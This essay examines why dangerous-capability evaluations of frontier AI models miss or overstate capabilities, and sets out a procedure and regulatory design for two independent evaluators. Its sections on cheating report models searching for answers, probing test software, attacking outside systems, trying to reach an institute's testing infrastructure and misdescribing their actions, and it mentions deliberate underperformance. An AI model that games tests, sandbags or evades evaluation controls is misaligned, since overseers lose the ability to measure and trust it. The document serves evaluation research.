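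An evaluator could miss a capability without making any single bad mistake, because small losses compound. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if an evaluator gets nine settings slightly wrong and each error lowers the model's performance by 5 per cent, 63 per cent of that performance remains. If each lowers it by 10 per cent, only 39 per cent remains. The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but Gringras and Salahshoor point out that a good choice in one setting can sometimes make up for a poor one in another.

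Readers often can't tell which settings an evaluator used. Among the papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 21.2 per cent disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. Most of these papers are not dangerous capability assessments, but if two evaluation reports gave equally little detail, readers could not reconcile their findings.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of one tool, web search. They gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, once with search and once without.

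| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The differences could be due to chance, since they are small and each agent ran only once under each condition. But the transcripts show that a tool can also hurt an agent's performance. With web search, Claude Opus 5.5 used starting data from a relevant paper it found instead of the data the problem specified. It did not make this mistake without web search. On another problem, it repeatedly reached its output limit with web search and gave no valid answer, but solved the problem without it. An evaluator who assumes that the best-equipped agent is always the strongest could miss a capability that a simpler set-up would show.

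### Model version, refusals and safeguards

Two evaluators can test different models that have the same name. Developers often continue training a model after giving outsiders an early version. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for an earlier version. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before.

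The gap between six and three successes could easily be due to chance. The industrial attack is stronger evidence, because an evaluator who had only the earlier version could have reported that Claude Mythos Preview could not carry it out. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set.

If an evaluator counts only completed tasks, safeguards such as refusals and filters on dangerous material can make a capable model look incapable. In a long task, a single refusal or blocked message can end an attempt that was going well. Repeating the test may not help, because the model may refuse the same request every time.

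Better safeguards can hide larger increases in capability. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. Suppose the models refused an evaluator's tasks at the same rates, and that when they didn't refuse, GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded half the time. GPT-6 Astra would then complete 8.5 per cent of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol 20.5 per cent, so the more capable model would appear less dangerous.

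That is only an illustration, because refusal rates on jailbreak prompts may not carry over to other tasks. But UK AISI's December results, from tests with the safeguards off, show how different the two models' underlying abilities are. Constantin reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Evaluators do not all face the same safeguards. Developers can switch off their cyber filters for UK AISI because it is a trusted testing partner. Other evaluators may have to use the public model, and OpenAI's models refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers high-risk. An evaluator who sends hundreds of hacking requests from an ordinary account might be considered high-risk and see less of the model's ability than a typical customer would.

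A test with safeguards on is useful because it shows what an ordinary user could get the model to do, but it does not show what would happen if someone stole the model or found a way around the safeguards. Two evaluators could therefore report very different results and both be right, if one tested the model with safeguards on and the other tested it with them off.

Safety precautions in a test can also lower a score. UK AISI gives models access to the open internet because a real attacker would have it. In a July test, AI agents took what UK AISI calls "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". A more cautious evaluator might prevent this by cutting off the internet, and then miss attacks that depend on internet access.

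### Scoring faults

A model can also solve a task and receive no credit. Chandra and colleagues converted the answers into numbers to make scoring reliable without an AI grader, but at first they still marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers wrong. When consulted, the physicists who had supplied the problems found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. After the corrections, GPT-6 Astra had solved every problem but one.

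Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 6 per cent of questions and the model is wrong on a different 2 per cent. Three-quarters of the model's apparent errors would then be errors in the key. A second evaluator using the same key would make the same mistakes, while one who worked out the answers independently would probably notice the disagreement.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check six widely used physics benchmarks. One scoring program gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the answer key wrote the same quantity as √6·P/18. On the three benchmarks that draw on public sources, the physicists examined 152 apparent errors and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from the questions, the answer keys or the graders.

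Two groups got very different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on the CritPt benchmark. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported that the model solved 32.3 per cent of 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues later measured 82.6 per cent on 56 of them, before changing any of the questions. Even if the model had failed the other 14, it would have scored about 66 per cent on the full set, roughly twice the original figure.

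Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. They had no access to the official answers and used solutions their own physicists derived, so they could not directly check where the official scoring went wrong. Still, a gap this large on the same questions shows that a single reported score can be a very poor measure of what a model can do.

Corrected scores can also mislead. On the physics section of Humanity's Last Exam, another benchmark in the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent, but the corrected version kept only 116 of the 202 questions. The average number of correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91, so the whole increase came from the shorter list. Dropping a flawed question is reasonable, but someone comparing the two percentages might think that dozens of correct answers had originally been marked wrong.

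The checking was also one-sided because, for four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. This was efficient for finding correct answers that had been marked wrong, but it could not find wrong answers that had been marked correct. An evaluator who reviews only the failures in a dangerous capability assessment would introduce the same bias.

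### Environment faults and cheating

In an agent test, the model works in an environment of simulated computers, files and networks. A fault in this environment can make a task impossible or too easy.

The set-up error in the test that UK AISI reported in December gave the models extra access at the start, which made the task easier. They still had to find their own way in, and Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Their success is strong evidence of hacking skill, but it doesn't show that they could have broken in from the intended starting point. Another evaluator who built the network correctly might have recorded fewer successes, and that lower score would have been a better measure of what the test was meant to assess.

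Models can also raise their scores by cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines this as using a prohibited or unintended shortcut to reach the goal. In the institute's cyberattack tests, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers outside the task and probed the testing software for the answer. Every model the institute examined tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder reports rates ranging from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

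Those rates count attempts to cheat, most of which may have failed. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them. A less careful evaluator could be badly misled. Suppose a model honestly solves a task in 10 per cent of runs and tries to cheat in another 12 per cent, and half of the cheating works. An evaluator who checks only whether the model found the flag would report a success rate of 16 per cent.

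Asking a model does not reliably reveal whether it cheated. When UK AISI asked models about their actions, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. Two evaluators who relied on the models' answers and reasoning could both accept the same invalid success. According to UK AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and checking for it slows down evaluators who are already short of time.

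Discarding every run in which a model cheated can lead evaluators to underestimate the model. A model that finds a shortcut may stop looking for the proper solution, even if it could have found one. Cheating on a hacking test may also require real hacking skill. In one of UK AISI's tests, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible, so the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but success would have demonstrated a dangerous capability even though the model had not solved the task. One evaluator might record such a run as a failure, while another might consider it the most alarming result of the test.

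### Which causes a second evaluator would expose

A second evaluator is most likely to expose a problem caused by the first evaluator's choices. If the problem comes from the model, the access the developer provides, or a shared benchmark, both evaluators will probably get the same wrong result.

| Cause | Usual effect on the result | Would a second evaluator expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Low token or time limit | Too low | Probably, unless both use the same default |
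| Weak scaffold, prompts or tools | Too low | Probably, if each evaluator develops its own |
| Fault in one evaluator's scoring or environment | Either direction | Probably, if the other evaluator builds a separate test |
| Undetected cheating | Too high | Probably, if the other evaluator's tasks have different loopholes |
| Refusals and filters | Too low | No, if both test the safeguarded model |
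| Early or faulty model version | Usually too low | No, if both receive the same version |
| Errors in a shared benchmark | Either direction | No, unless one evaluator checks the questions and answers |

A model might also deliberately perform below its ability during a test, which could mislead two evaluators in the same way.

For the causes in the first group, a second organisation with different methods is likely to add most when the first has failed to think of a useful prompt or tool. An evaluator can discover that its token limit is too low by raising it, and can find many scoring faults by reading transcripts, but it is much harder for it to notice that it has overlooked a useful prompt or tool.

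A second evaluator adds less when both evaluators miss capabilities for the same reason. Suppose that refusals hide 10 per cent of a model's dangerous capabilities from both evaluators, and that each independently misses 22 per cent of the rest. Each evaluator then misses about 30 per cent overall, and both miss the same 14 per cent or so. If the developer removes the safeguards for testing, and each evaluator then independently misses 22 per cent of all the capabilities, a single evaluator's miss rate falls from 30 to 22 per cent. The pair's falls from 14 to 5 per cent, a reduction of about two-thirds. Better access therefore reduces misses proportionally more when there are two evaluators.

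## How to investigate and resolve a disagreement between evaluators

When two evaluators get different scores for the same model, investigators cannot identify the cause from the scores alone, because a small token budget, a weak scaffold, a grading fault or undetected cheating could each produce the same gap. Suppose evaluators A and B each let a model make 20 attempts to break into a simulated server. A records 3 successes (15 per cent) and B records 11 (55 per cent). If the threshold is success in half of all attempts, the model crosses it only in B's test.

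A and B can look for the cause in eight steps:

1. Fix both reports before either evaluator sees the other's.
2. Check that both tested the same model and asked the same question.
3. Work out whether chance could explain the gap.
4. Exchange settings and transcripts.
5. Run each other's set-up.
6. Raise the budget until the score stops rising.
7. Send whatever is still in dispute to arbitration.
8. Publish both original results and the explanation.

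The easy checks come early because they may resolve the disagreement. Some gaps are not worth investigating. UK AISI describes advice from France's evaluation institute, INESIA, that evaluators with limited resources should first ask which results would change the next step. If A had found 60 per cent and B 90 per cent, the model would be over the threshold either way, and the evaluators could explain the difference later.

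### Before the evaluators compare notes

An evaluator that learns its partner scored higher may quietly rerun a few attempts or soften its conclusion. To prevent this, each evaluator should give the regulator a dated report of its score, its settings and the approaches it did not try before they compare results. Either can correct a mistake later, but the correction appears beside the original. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which evaluators review and approve their experiments, and even a draft report, before they begin working with the model.

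A and B should then compare the exact model version they tested, its safeguards and the company that hosted it. An open model can perform worse with one hosting company than another, for example because the host compressed it to save money or set up the prompt format incorrectly. They should also check that they assumed the same kind of attacker.

For small numbers of attempts, Fisher's exact test can show whether chance is a plausible explanation. A and B saw 14 successes in 40 attempts altogether. If it made no difference who ran the test, those 14 would fall at random among A's 20 attempts and B's 20. A split at least as uneven as 3 and 11 would then occur only about 2 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.02), which is a reason to look for another cause. With ten attempts each, the evidence would be much weaker, because a gap at least as large as 2 in 10 against 5 in 10 arises by chance about 35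 per cent of the time.

This calculation assumes that A and B repeated a single task. If they had tried 20 different tasks once each, they would need to compare the results task by task, because the same totals can give different answers. Suppose B solved the three tasks that A solved and eight more. All eight tasks on which they differ favour B, and a split at least this uneven would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if the evaluators were equally good at eliciting the skill. If B solved 11 tasks but none of A's three, the split would be 11 to 3, and one at least this uneven would happen about 6 per cent of the time. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can rely on implicit assumptions and misstate the uncertainty.

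Evaluators who compare 50 tasks may well see a gap as unlikely as this one by luck alone. They are also much more likely to find a meaningless difference if they keep adding attempts until it looks significant. Fixing the number of attempts in advance is safer, as is continuing until the estimates are precise enough. AISI's open-source tool optstop does roughly the latter.

### Finding the cause

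Reading the transcripts is usually the quickest way to find a likely cause. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would help the model solve more tasks. A's transcripts might show that in most of the 17 failures, the model was still making progress when its tokens ran out. If an AI model did the grading, the evaluators should also exchange the grader's logs, because the error may be in the grading.

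Reading transcripts can also shrink the gap. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of attempted cheating that would equal two or three of B's 20 runs. If three of B's successes were cheats, 8 would remain, and a gap as large as 3 against 8 arises by chance about 16 per cent of the time. A and B should therefore repeat the chance calculation after reviewing the transcripts and before paying for new runs.

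Suppose all the successes are valid, but evaluator A used a small token budget and evaluator B a large one. They also used different scaffolds, so either the budget or the scaffold could explain the gap in their results. To separate the two effects, the evaluators run each scaffold with each budget, making 20 attempts per combination.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| A's scaffold | 15% | 45% |
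| B's scaffold | 20% | 55% |

The larger budget adds 30 percentage points with A's scaffold and 35 with B's, or 32.5 on average. B's scaffold adds 5 points with the small budget and 10 with the large one, or 7.5 on average. The budget therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the original 40-point gap. Each average has a standard error of about 10 points, so the effect of the budget is clear, but the effect of the scaffold could be due to chance. A and B would need roughly seven times as many attempts to be reasonably sure that B's scaffold is better, and they may decide that finding out is not worth the money.

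Running all four combinations also shows whether two changes help only when made together. If both new combinations had scored 15 per cent, neither the budget nor the scaffold would have helped without the other, and an evaluator who changed only one would have wrongly concluded that it did not matter.

The crossed runs need only 40 new attempts, which would cost at most about $400 at the roughly $10 that AISI paid for an average attempt with 50 million tokens. The evaluators could save some of this by using the log of a long run to get the small-budget result, counting only the successes that came before the smaller limit. But in a July review of ways to score agents, METR (2026) cautions that an agent may use a different strategy if it knows it has longer to work, so this shortcut is reliable only if the agent would have behaved the same way with the smaller budget.

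B's large budget may be too small as well. The evaluators should keep raising it until the score levels off, but for some tasks that may not happen at any budget they can afford. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in the range it tested. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that a plateau can also be false, because the model may have reached a limit on time or on the number of steps while it still had tokens left.

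Evaluators need to set a maximum budget in advance, preferably based on what the attacker they are worried about could spend, and report the score at several budgets up to it. If the score is still rising at the maximum, they should say so. The security company Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. Cost per success is a sensible guide to spending, but an evaluator who stops where it is lowest will miss tasks that only longer runs complete.

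### What to send to arbitration and what to publish

By this stage, A and B may still disagree about whether a particular success was valid or whether an attacker would have had the help B gave the model. An arbiter can decide these questions from the transcripts, preferably without knowing which evaluator produced them. The arbiter should rule only on these questions and not vote on whether the model has the capability. Cooper and colleagues report that 13 centres in the English screening trial used a single arbiter and 33 used a group. A group seems better for judging what help is realistic, because that may require knowledge of both hacking and AI.

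The final report should give both the original and corrected scores, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes did in its 2024 pilot. If A and B published only an agreed 55 per cent, readers would not know that one of two competent evaluators had recorded 15 per cent, and they could not learn from the case how often evaluators miss things or why.

Some explanations of a disagreement are too dangerous to publish in full. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* for reporting principles that make results easier to compare. According to UK AISI's summary, the piece also favours withholding sensitive details, such as cyberattack datasets and jailbreak methods. A and B could safely publish that the small budget caused most of the gap. If a particular prompt had caused it, they could publish that fact and give the prompt only to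 the regulator and the developer.

### Why the higher result should stand

The investigation may take weeks, and the developer may want to release the model sooner, so the regulator needs a default rule. It should treat the higher result as a lower bound on the model's capability until someone shows that the result came from a scoring error, leaked answers, cheating or unrealistic help.

If B's 11 successes are valid, A's 17 failures do not contradict them. Anyone who wants to rely on A's lower number should therefore have to find something wrong with B's result, not just point out that another competent evaluator got a lower one.

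The lower bound of 55 per cent is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 attempts. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 32 to 77 per cent. A regulator whose threshold is success in half of all attempts would need more attempts with B's set-up, not A's, to be confident that the model crosses it.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is a hard case for the default rule. METR estimated the model's time horizon, here the length of task it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were left out, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Two evaluators with the same transcripts could therefore have differed by a factor of more than 20 because of one scoring decision. Under the default rule, the 270-hour figure doesn't count, because METR had identified the cheating. The 71-hour figure can't be used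 as a lower bound either, because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. That leaves 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, as the figure supported by honest successes. The model may be able to do much more, and METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

Evaluators will probably argue most about what counts as "unrealistic help". *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared runs with and without feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the feedback helped considerably on some benchmarks. Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in has worked, but not for someone asking how to make a pathogen, who has no answer key. A large compute budget is realistic for only some attackers, since, as AISI notes, malicious actors differ in their skills and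 in the computing power they can use. In the example, B's result is a lower bound on what an attacker with the large budget could do, and the 15 to 20 per cent from the small-budget runs is a better guide for an attacker with less computing power.

### Alarmism and averages

The rule could reward alarmism, because an evaluator that wants attention, or thinks AI development should slow down, has a reason to report the highest number it can. But it must produce successes and hand over the transcripts, and its partner has a strong reason to look for faults in them. This makes a valid success rate much harder to exaggerate than an opinion. The rule would be dangerous if evaluators could keep their transcripts secret, so a regulator should not apply it to a result that nobody else can inspect.

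The alternatives reward leniency, which is harder to detect. If the regulator averaged the two scores, an evaluator could halve its partner's result by making little effort, and its transcripts would show only failed attempts.

Under this rule, a false alarm could delay a harmless model or lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards while A and B investigate. The regulator can limit these problems by having someone review the successful transcripts first, which for B means reading 11 logs.

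A more technical objection is that taking only the higher result, rather than averaging, seems to throw away half of the data. The higher of two noisy scores also tends to be too high. If two evaluators with equally good set-ups each make 20 attempts at a task that the model completes 35 per cent of the time, the higher score will average about 41 per cent. When chance could easily explain a gap, A and B should therefore combine their attempts and report the overall rate.

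When the set-ups differ, an average of their scores is not useful. The average of 15 and 55 per cent is 35 per cent, but no combination in the table scored close to that, and an attacker would choose the set-up that works best rather than pick one at random. The lower score also shows that the model needs a large budget to succeed reliably. Publishing all four results preserves this information, which an average would hide.

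### Disagreements about what a result means

Evaluators can agree about what a model did and still disagree about how dangerous it is. UK AISI and CAISI ranked Kimi K3 well below the leading models at cyberattack, but also judged it able to attack weak networks on its own. Both are fair readings of the same ten attempts on the simulated company network, one of which succeeded. If one evaluator led with the first statement and another with the second, the public would think they had found different things.

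More runs would not settle a disagreement of this kind, because whether one success implies a serious risk depends on how many real networks are like the simulated one. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and contained a deliberate way in. Data on company security would help the evaluators find out how common such networks are more than another ten attempts would.

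The same problem arises in tests of biological and chemical knowledge. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that red-team exercises, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, usually end as soon as the output appears and rarely measure what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search. Two evaluators could agree that a model explains a dangerous procedure but disagree about how much it adds to what a search engine provides. They could resolve this with an uplift study, but not by running each other's prompts.

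Conversely, evaluators may agree about the risk even when the measurement is very uncertain. METR did not trust any of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol but concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Each evaluator should therefore report what the model did separately from their interpretation of it, and list the assumptions that connect the two. The default rule applies only to what the model did. One interpretation should not prevail over another just because it is more alarming. If the evaluators still disagree after comparing their assumptions, the regulator should see both arguments.

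### Why agreement reassures less than it seems

If A and B had both reported no successes, nobody would have investigated, even though two failures to find a capability can be weak evidence that it is absent.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has some capability, and that each evaluator would miss it 30 per cent of the time and would never raise a false alarm. After one evaluator finds nothing, the chance that the model has the capability falls to 7 per cent. If a second evaluator also finds nothing, it falls to 2.2 per cent if their misses are independent, but only to 4.6 per cent if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. If they always miss the same things, it stays at 7 per cent.

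The number of attempts also limits what evaluators can conclude when a model never succeeds. If a model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate with that set-up could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If a second evaluator with an equivalent set-up also sees 20 failures in 20 attempts, the upper limit falls to 7 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

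Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out when a clean result, meaning a test that finds no failures, is strong evidence. For frequent harms, a modest benchmark is enough, and a clean result can outweigh one reproduced failure. For rare harms, under Kaur's assumptions, no feasible benchmark is large enough. An audit of eight test suites found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Using two evaluators doubles the number of attempts, which does little to make up that shortfall.

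Evaluators could look for shared misses by rerunning a sample of the tasks on which both recorded only failures, this time with a much larger budget or an unusual scaffold. There is a partial precedent in breast screening, where some English centres, according to Cooper and colleagues, used arbitration even when both readers wanted to recall the woman. But those centres were trying to reduce recalls, so their extra check could remove false alarms but could not catch cancers that both readers had missed.

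### Estimating what both evaluators missed

A method called capture-recapture seems to offer a way to count shared misses without finding them. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that it comes mostly from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate animal populations. Suppose they catch 50 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. Later they catch 40 fish, and 10 have tags. A quarter of the second catch is tagged, so the 50 tagged fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake, which gives a total of about 200.

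The same reasoning works for two lists. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* compared official death records with church records to estimate how many deaths neither had recorded. Let a be the number of cases on both lists, b the number only on the first and c the number only on the second. If the lists are independent, the second contains the same share of the cases on the first list as of the cases missing from it. With x for the number of cases missing from both, this means that a / (a + b) = c / (c + x), which simplifies to:

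x = b × c / a

The English screening data show how badly this can go wrong. Among the women whose second reader was blinded, the first readers found 3,066 cancers and the second readers found 3,226. Together they found 3,355, so 2,937 were found by both readers, 129 only by the first and 289 only by the second. The formula gives 129 × 289 / 2,937, or about 13 cancers that both missed, which would mean the readers found 99.6 per cent of all the cancers.

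But over the next three years, 724 of the women who had not been recalled were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, more than 50 times the estimate. Many of those cancers must have grown after the screening, so the comparison is not quite fair. *Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme* (Bennett, Sellars and Moss, 2011) found 0.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the first year after a clear screening in an earlier period. At that rate, about 200 would have appeared in the blinded group within a year, and a larger share of these than of the 724 were probably present at the screening. Even if only 18 per cent of the 724 were visible errors, as in the Swiss study where radiologists re-read old mammograms, readers would have missed about 130 cancers, ten times the estimate.

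Arbitration explains a little of the shortfall, because the 3,355 cancers exclude any that only one reader flagged and the arbiters dismissed. But even if the arbiters dismissed 100 cancers that only the first reader flagged and 100 that only the second flagged, including them would raise the estimate only to about 30.

The main reason is that the readers' misses are correlated. Both find the obvious cancers and miss the faint ones, so their lists overlap heavily and the search looks almost complete. The earlier example of easy and hard capabilities has the same problem. Out of 1,000 capabilities, both evaluators find about 552, and each finds about 148 that the other misses. The formula estimates that both miss about 39, but they actually both miss about 152.

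Two lists are not enough to estimate how large this error is. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that researchers cannot directly test whether two sources are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources for this reason. A third evaluator would help in the same way, but only if its methods could find what the other two tend to miss.

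The estimate can still be useful as a warning. Suppose A and B each find ten weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and only two are the same. The formula suggests that they have missed another 32 (8 × 8 / 2), so they should keep looking. If their misses are positively correlated, the true number is probably higher. It could be lower if they specialise in different kinds of weakness, because their findings would then overlap little even if they had found nearly everything. A small estimate is not reassuring, as the English data show. If neither evaluator finds anything, the formula gives no estimate because it divides zero by zero.

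## How to design a two-evaluator requirement and what it costs

If a law required two evaluators but specified nothing else, a developer could choose two lenient ones, give each a week and have them test different things. Such details determine whether the second evaluator has a real chance to find what the first missed. Current AI rules leave most of them unspecified, but credit rating and pollution control offer some lessons.

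### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union comes closest to a two-evaluator rule. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, and a developer can show compliance by signing a voluntary code. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a developer tests its own model for each serious risk, such as cyberattack, and has independent outside evaluators test it too.

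If the developer counts as an evaluator, adding one outside evaluator makes two. But the appendix on outside evaluators sets no minimum number and does not require them to test the same capabilities as the developer. The developer could test whether its model can break into company networks while an outsider tests whether it can write malicious software, and both would have assessed the risk of cyberattack. The code defines "independent" as free from the developer's control and money, and does not address whether two outside evaluators are independent of each other.

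A developer can also skip outside testing if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the full process, or if the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Developers promise less in their own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria in December 2025. Anthropic scored highest on letting third parties replicate capability tests, with 50 per cent, and OpenAI came next with 25 per cent. Both companies reserved the right to decide whether to allow it. All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. These scores measure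 written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given outsiders deeper access since then.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such frameworks. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that uses one evaluator might therefore be fined if its framework promised two, but it would not be violating a framework that made no such promise.

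The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the leading developers in this industry body but sets no standard. It distinguishes between outsiders who rerun the developer's tests and outsiders who apply their own methods. A rerun can expose mistakes in the original test, while a new method can reveal a risk that the developer's tests could not detect. According to the report, confidence grows when several independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods, but it doesn't recommend that developers arrange this.

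According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who rerun tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is a sensible way to check borderline verdicts but a poor way to find dangerous capabilities that the first evaluator missed. If an evaluator's token budget is far too small, the model may fail every task and appear far below the threshold, so nobody would repeat the test.

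None of these documents commits a developer to having two outside evaluators test the same capability.

### Two credit ratings for one product

The European Union already has a two-evaluator rule in finance. Structured finance products bundle many loans into securities, and credit rating agencies judge how likely investors are to lose money on them. *Article 8c Double credit rating of structured finance instruments*, published by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, requires a company that wants such a product rated to appoint at least two agencies to rate it independently of each other.

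The British version of the rule, in Better Regulation's *Article 8c Double credit rating of securitisation instruments*, bars the two agencies from belonging to the same group or owning shares in each other. An AI rule could easily copy this condition. A companion provision, Better Regulation's *Article 8d Use of multiple credit rating agencies*, is weaker. Companies that hire two or more agencies must consider one with no more than 10 per cent of the market, but they can comply without appointing one if they document the decision.

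The evidence on the European reforms is mixed. SUERF's *Effectiveness of EU CRA regulations in curbing rating shopping and catering* found that "rating catering", in which an agency colludes with its client on a favourable rating, seems to have disappeared since the financial crisis. But the reforms had only a limited effect on "rating shopping", in which the client collects ratings and uses the ones it likes. One likely reason is that companies can decide which ratings to report. Another is that three or more agencies can rate the same product, so requiring two ratings may not stop a company from choosing among them.

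This evidence is indirect because it relies on the interest investors demanded. Before the crisis, they demanded more interest when agencies agreed, apparently because they saw agreement as a warning sign. Several reforms also took effect together, so the results cannot isolate the effect of the two-ratings rule.

An AI developer could exploit the same loophole. Suppose each evaluator would miss a capability 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If the developer hires exactly two, both will miss it 9 per cent of the time. If it can quietly hire four and submit any two reports, then about 35 per cent of the time it will have two that missed the capability, which is worse than the 30 per cent from using one evaluator and publishing whatever it finds. A rule should therefore require developers to register every evaluation before it begins and submit every result.

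### The Gujarat experiment

Better evidence on how to choose and pay examiners comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution each year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator over two years. They took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to the new system, which had four parts:

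- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings again, in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

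Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges' checks found that 59 per cent did. The new system made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more violations under the new rules, so the reform did more than attract better auditors.

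The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones cut the most. According to 3ie, which helped fund the research, the regulator began changing its rules in response.

The four parts were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that they depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business even if some readings were checked. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, although that comparison was not randomised.

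The pollution auditors in Gujarat were mostly dishonest rather than incapable, since they knew how to measure pollution and often didn't. An AI evaluator may work honestly and still fail to find the prompt that brings out a capability. Random assignment and central payment would remove a reason for evaluators to be lenient, but would not improve their methods.

Copying Gujarat's accuracy pay directly would be risky. The colleges' readings there were a good guide to the truth, but a second AI evaluator could miss the same capability as the first. If a regulator paid evaluators for matching, both would then earn the bonus. It would be safer to pay for valid successes, or to test evaluators on models that researchers have trained to have a known, hidden skill.

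### The main design choices

The regulator has to decide how much the two evaluators' work should overlap. For the capability it most fears missing, each evaluator should do the whole assessment, because splitting the subjects would leave that capability with only one evaluator. Having the second evaluator repeat only a sample of the tasks costs less and can still expose careless work. Either way, the regulator should name the capability that both must test, so that a developer cannot comply by hiring one evaluator for cyberattacks and another for biology.

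The regulator should choose the evaluators and pay them from a fund that developers finance, so that developers can't shop for lenient ones. Random selection is less suited to AI evaluation than it was to Gujarat's audits, where 42 firms took part in the first year, because only a few organisations can test a leading AI model properly and they have different strengths. The regulator can keep a separate list of evaluators for each subject and draw from that. It should admit small or new organisations only if they show enough skill, because a weak second evaluator may add less than a bigger budget for the first.

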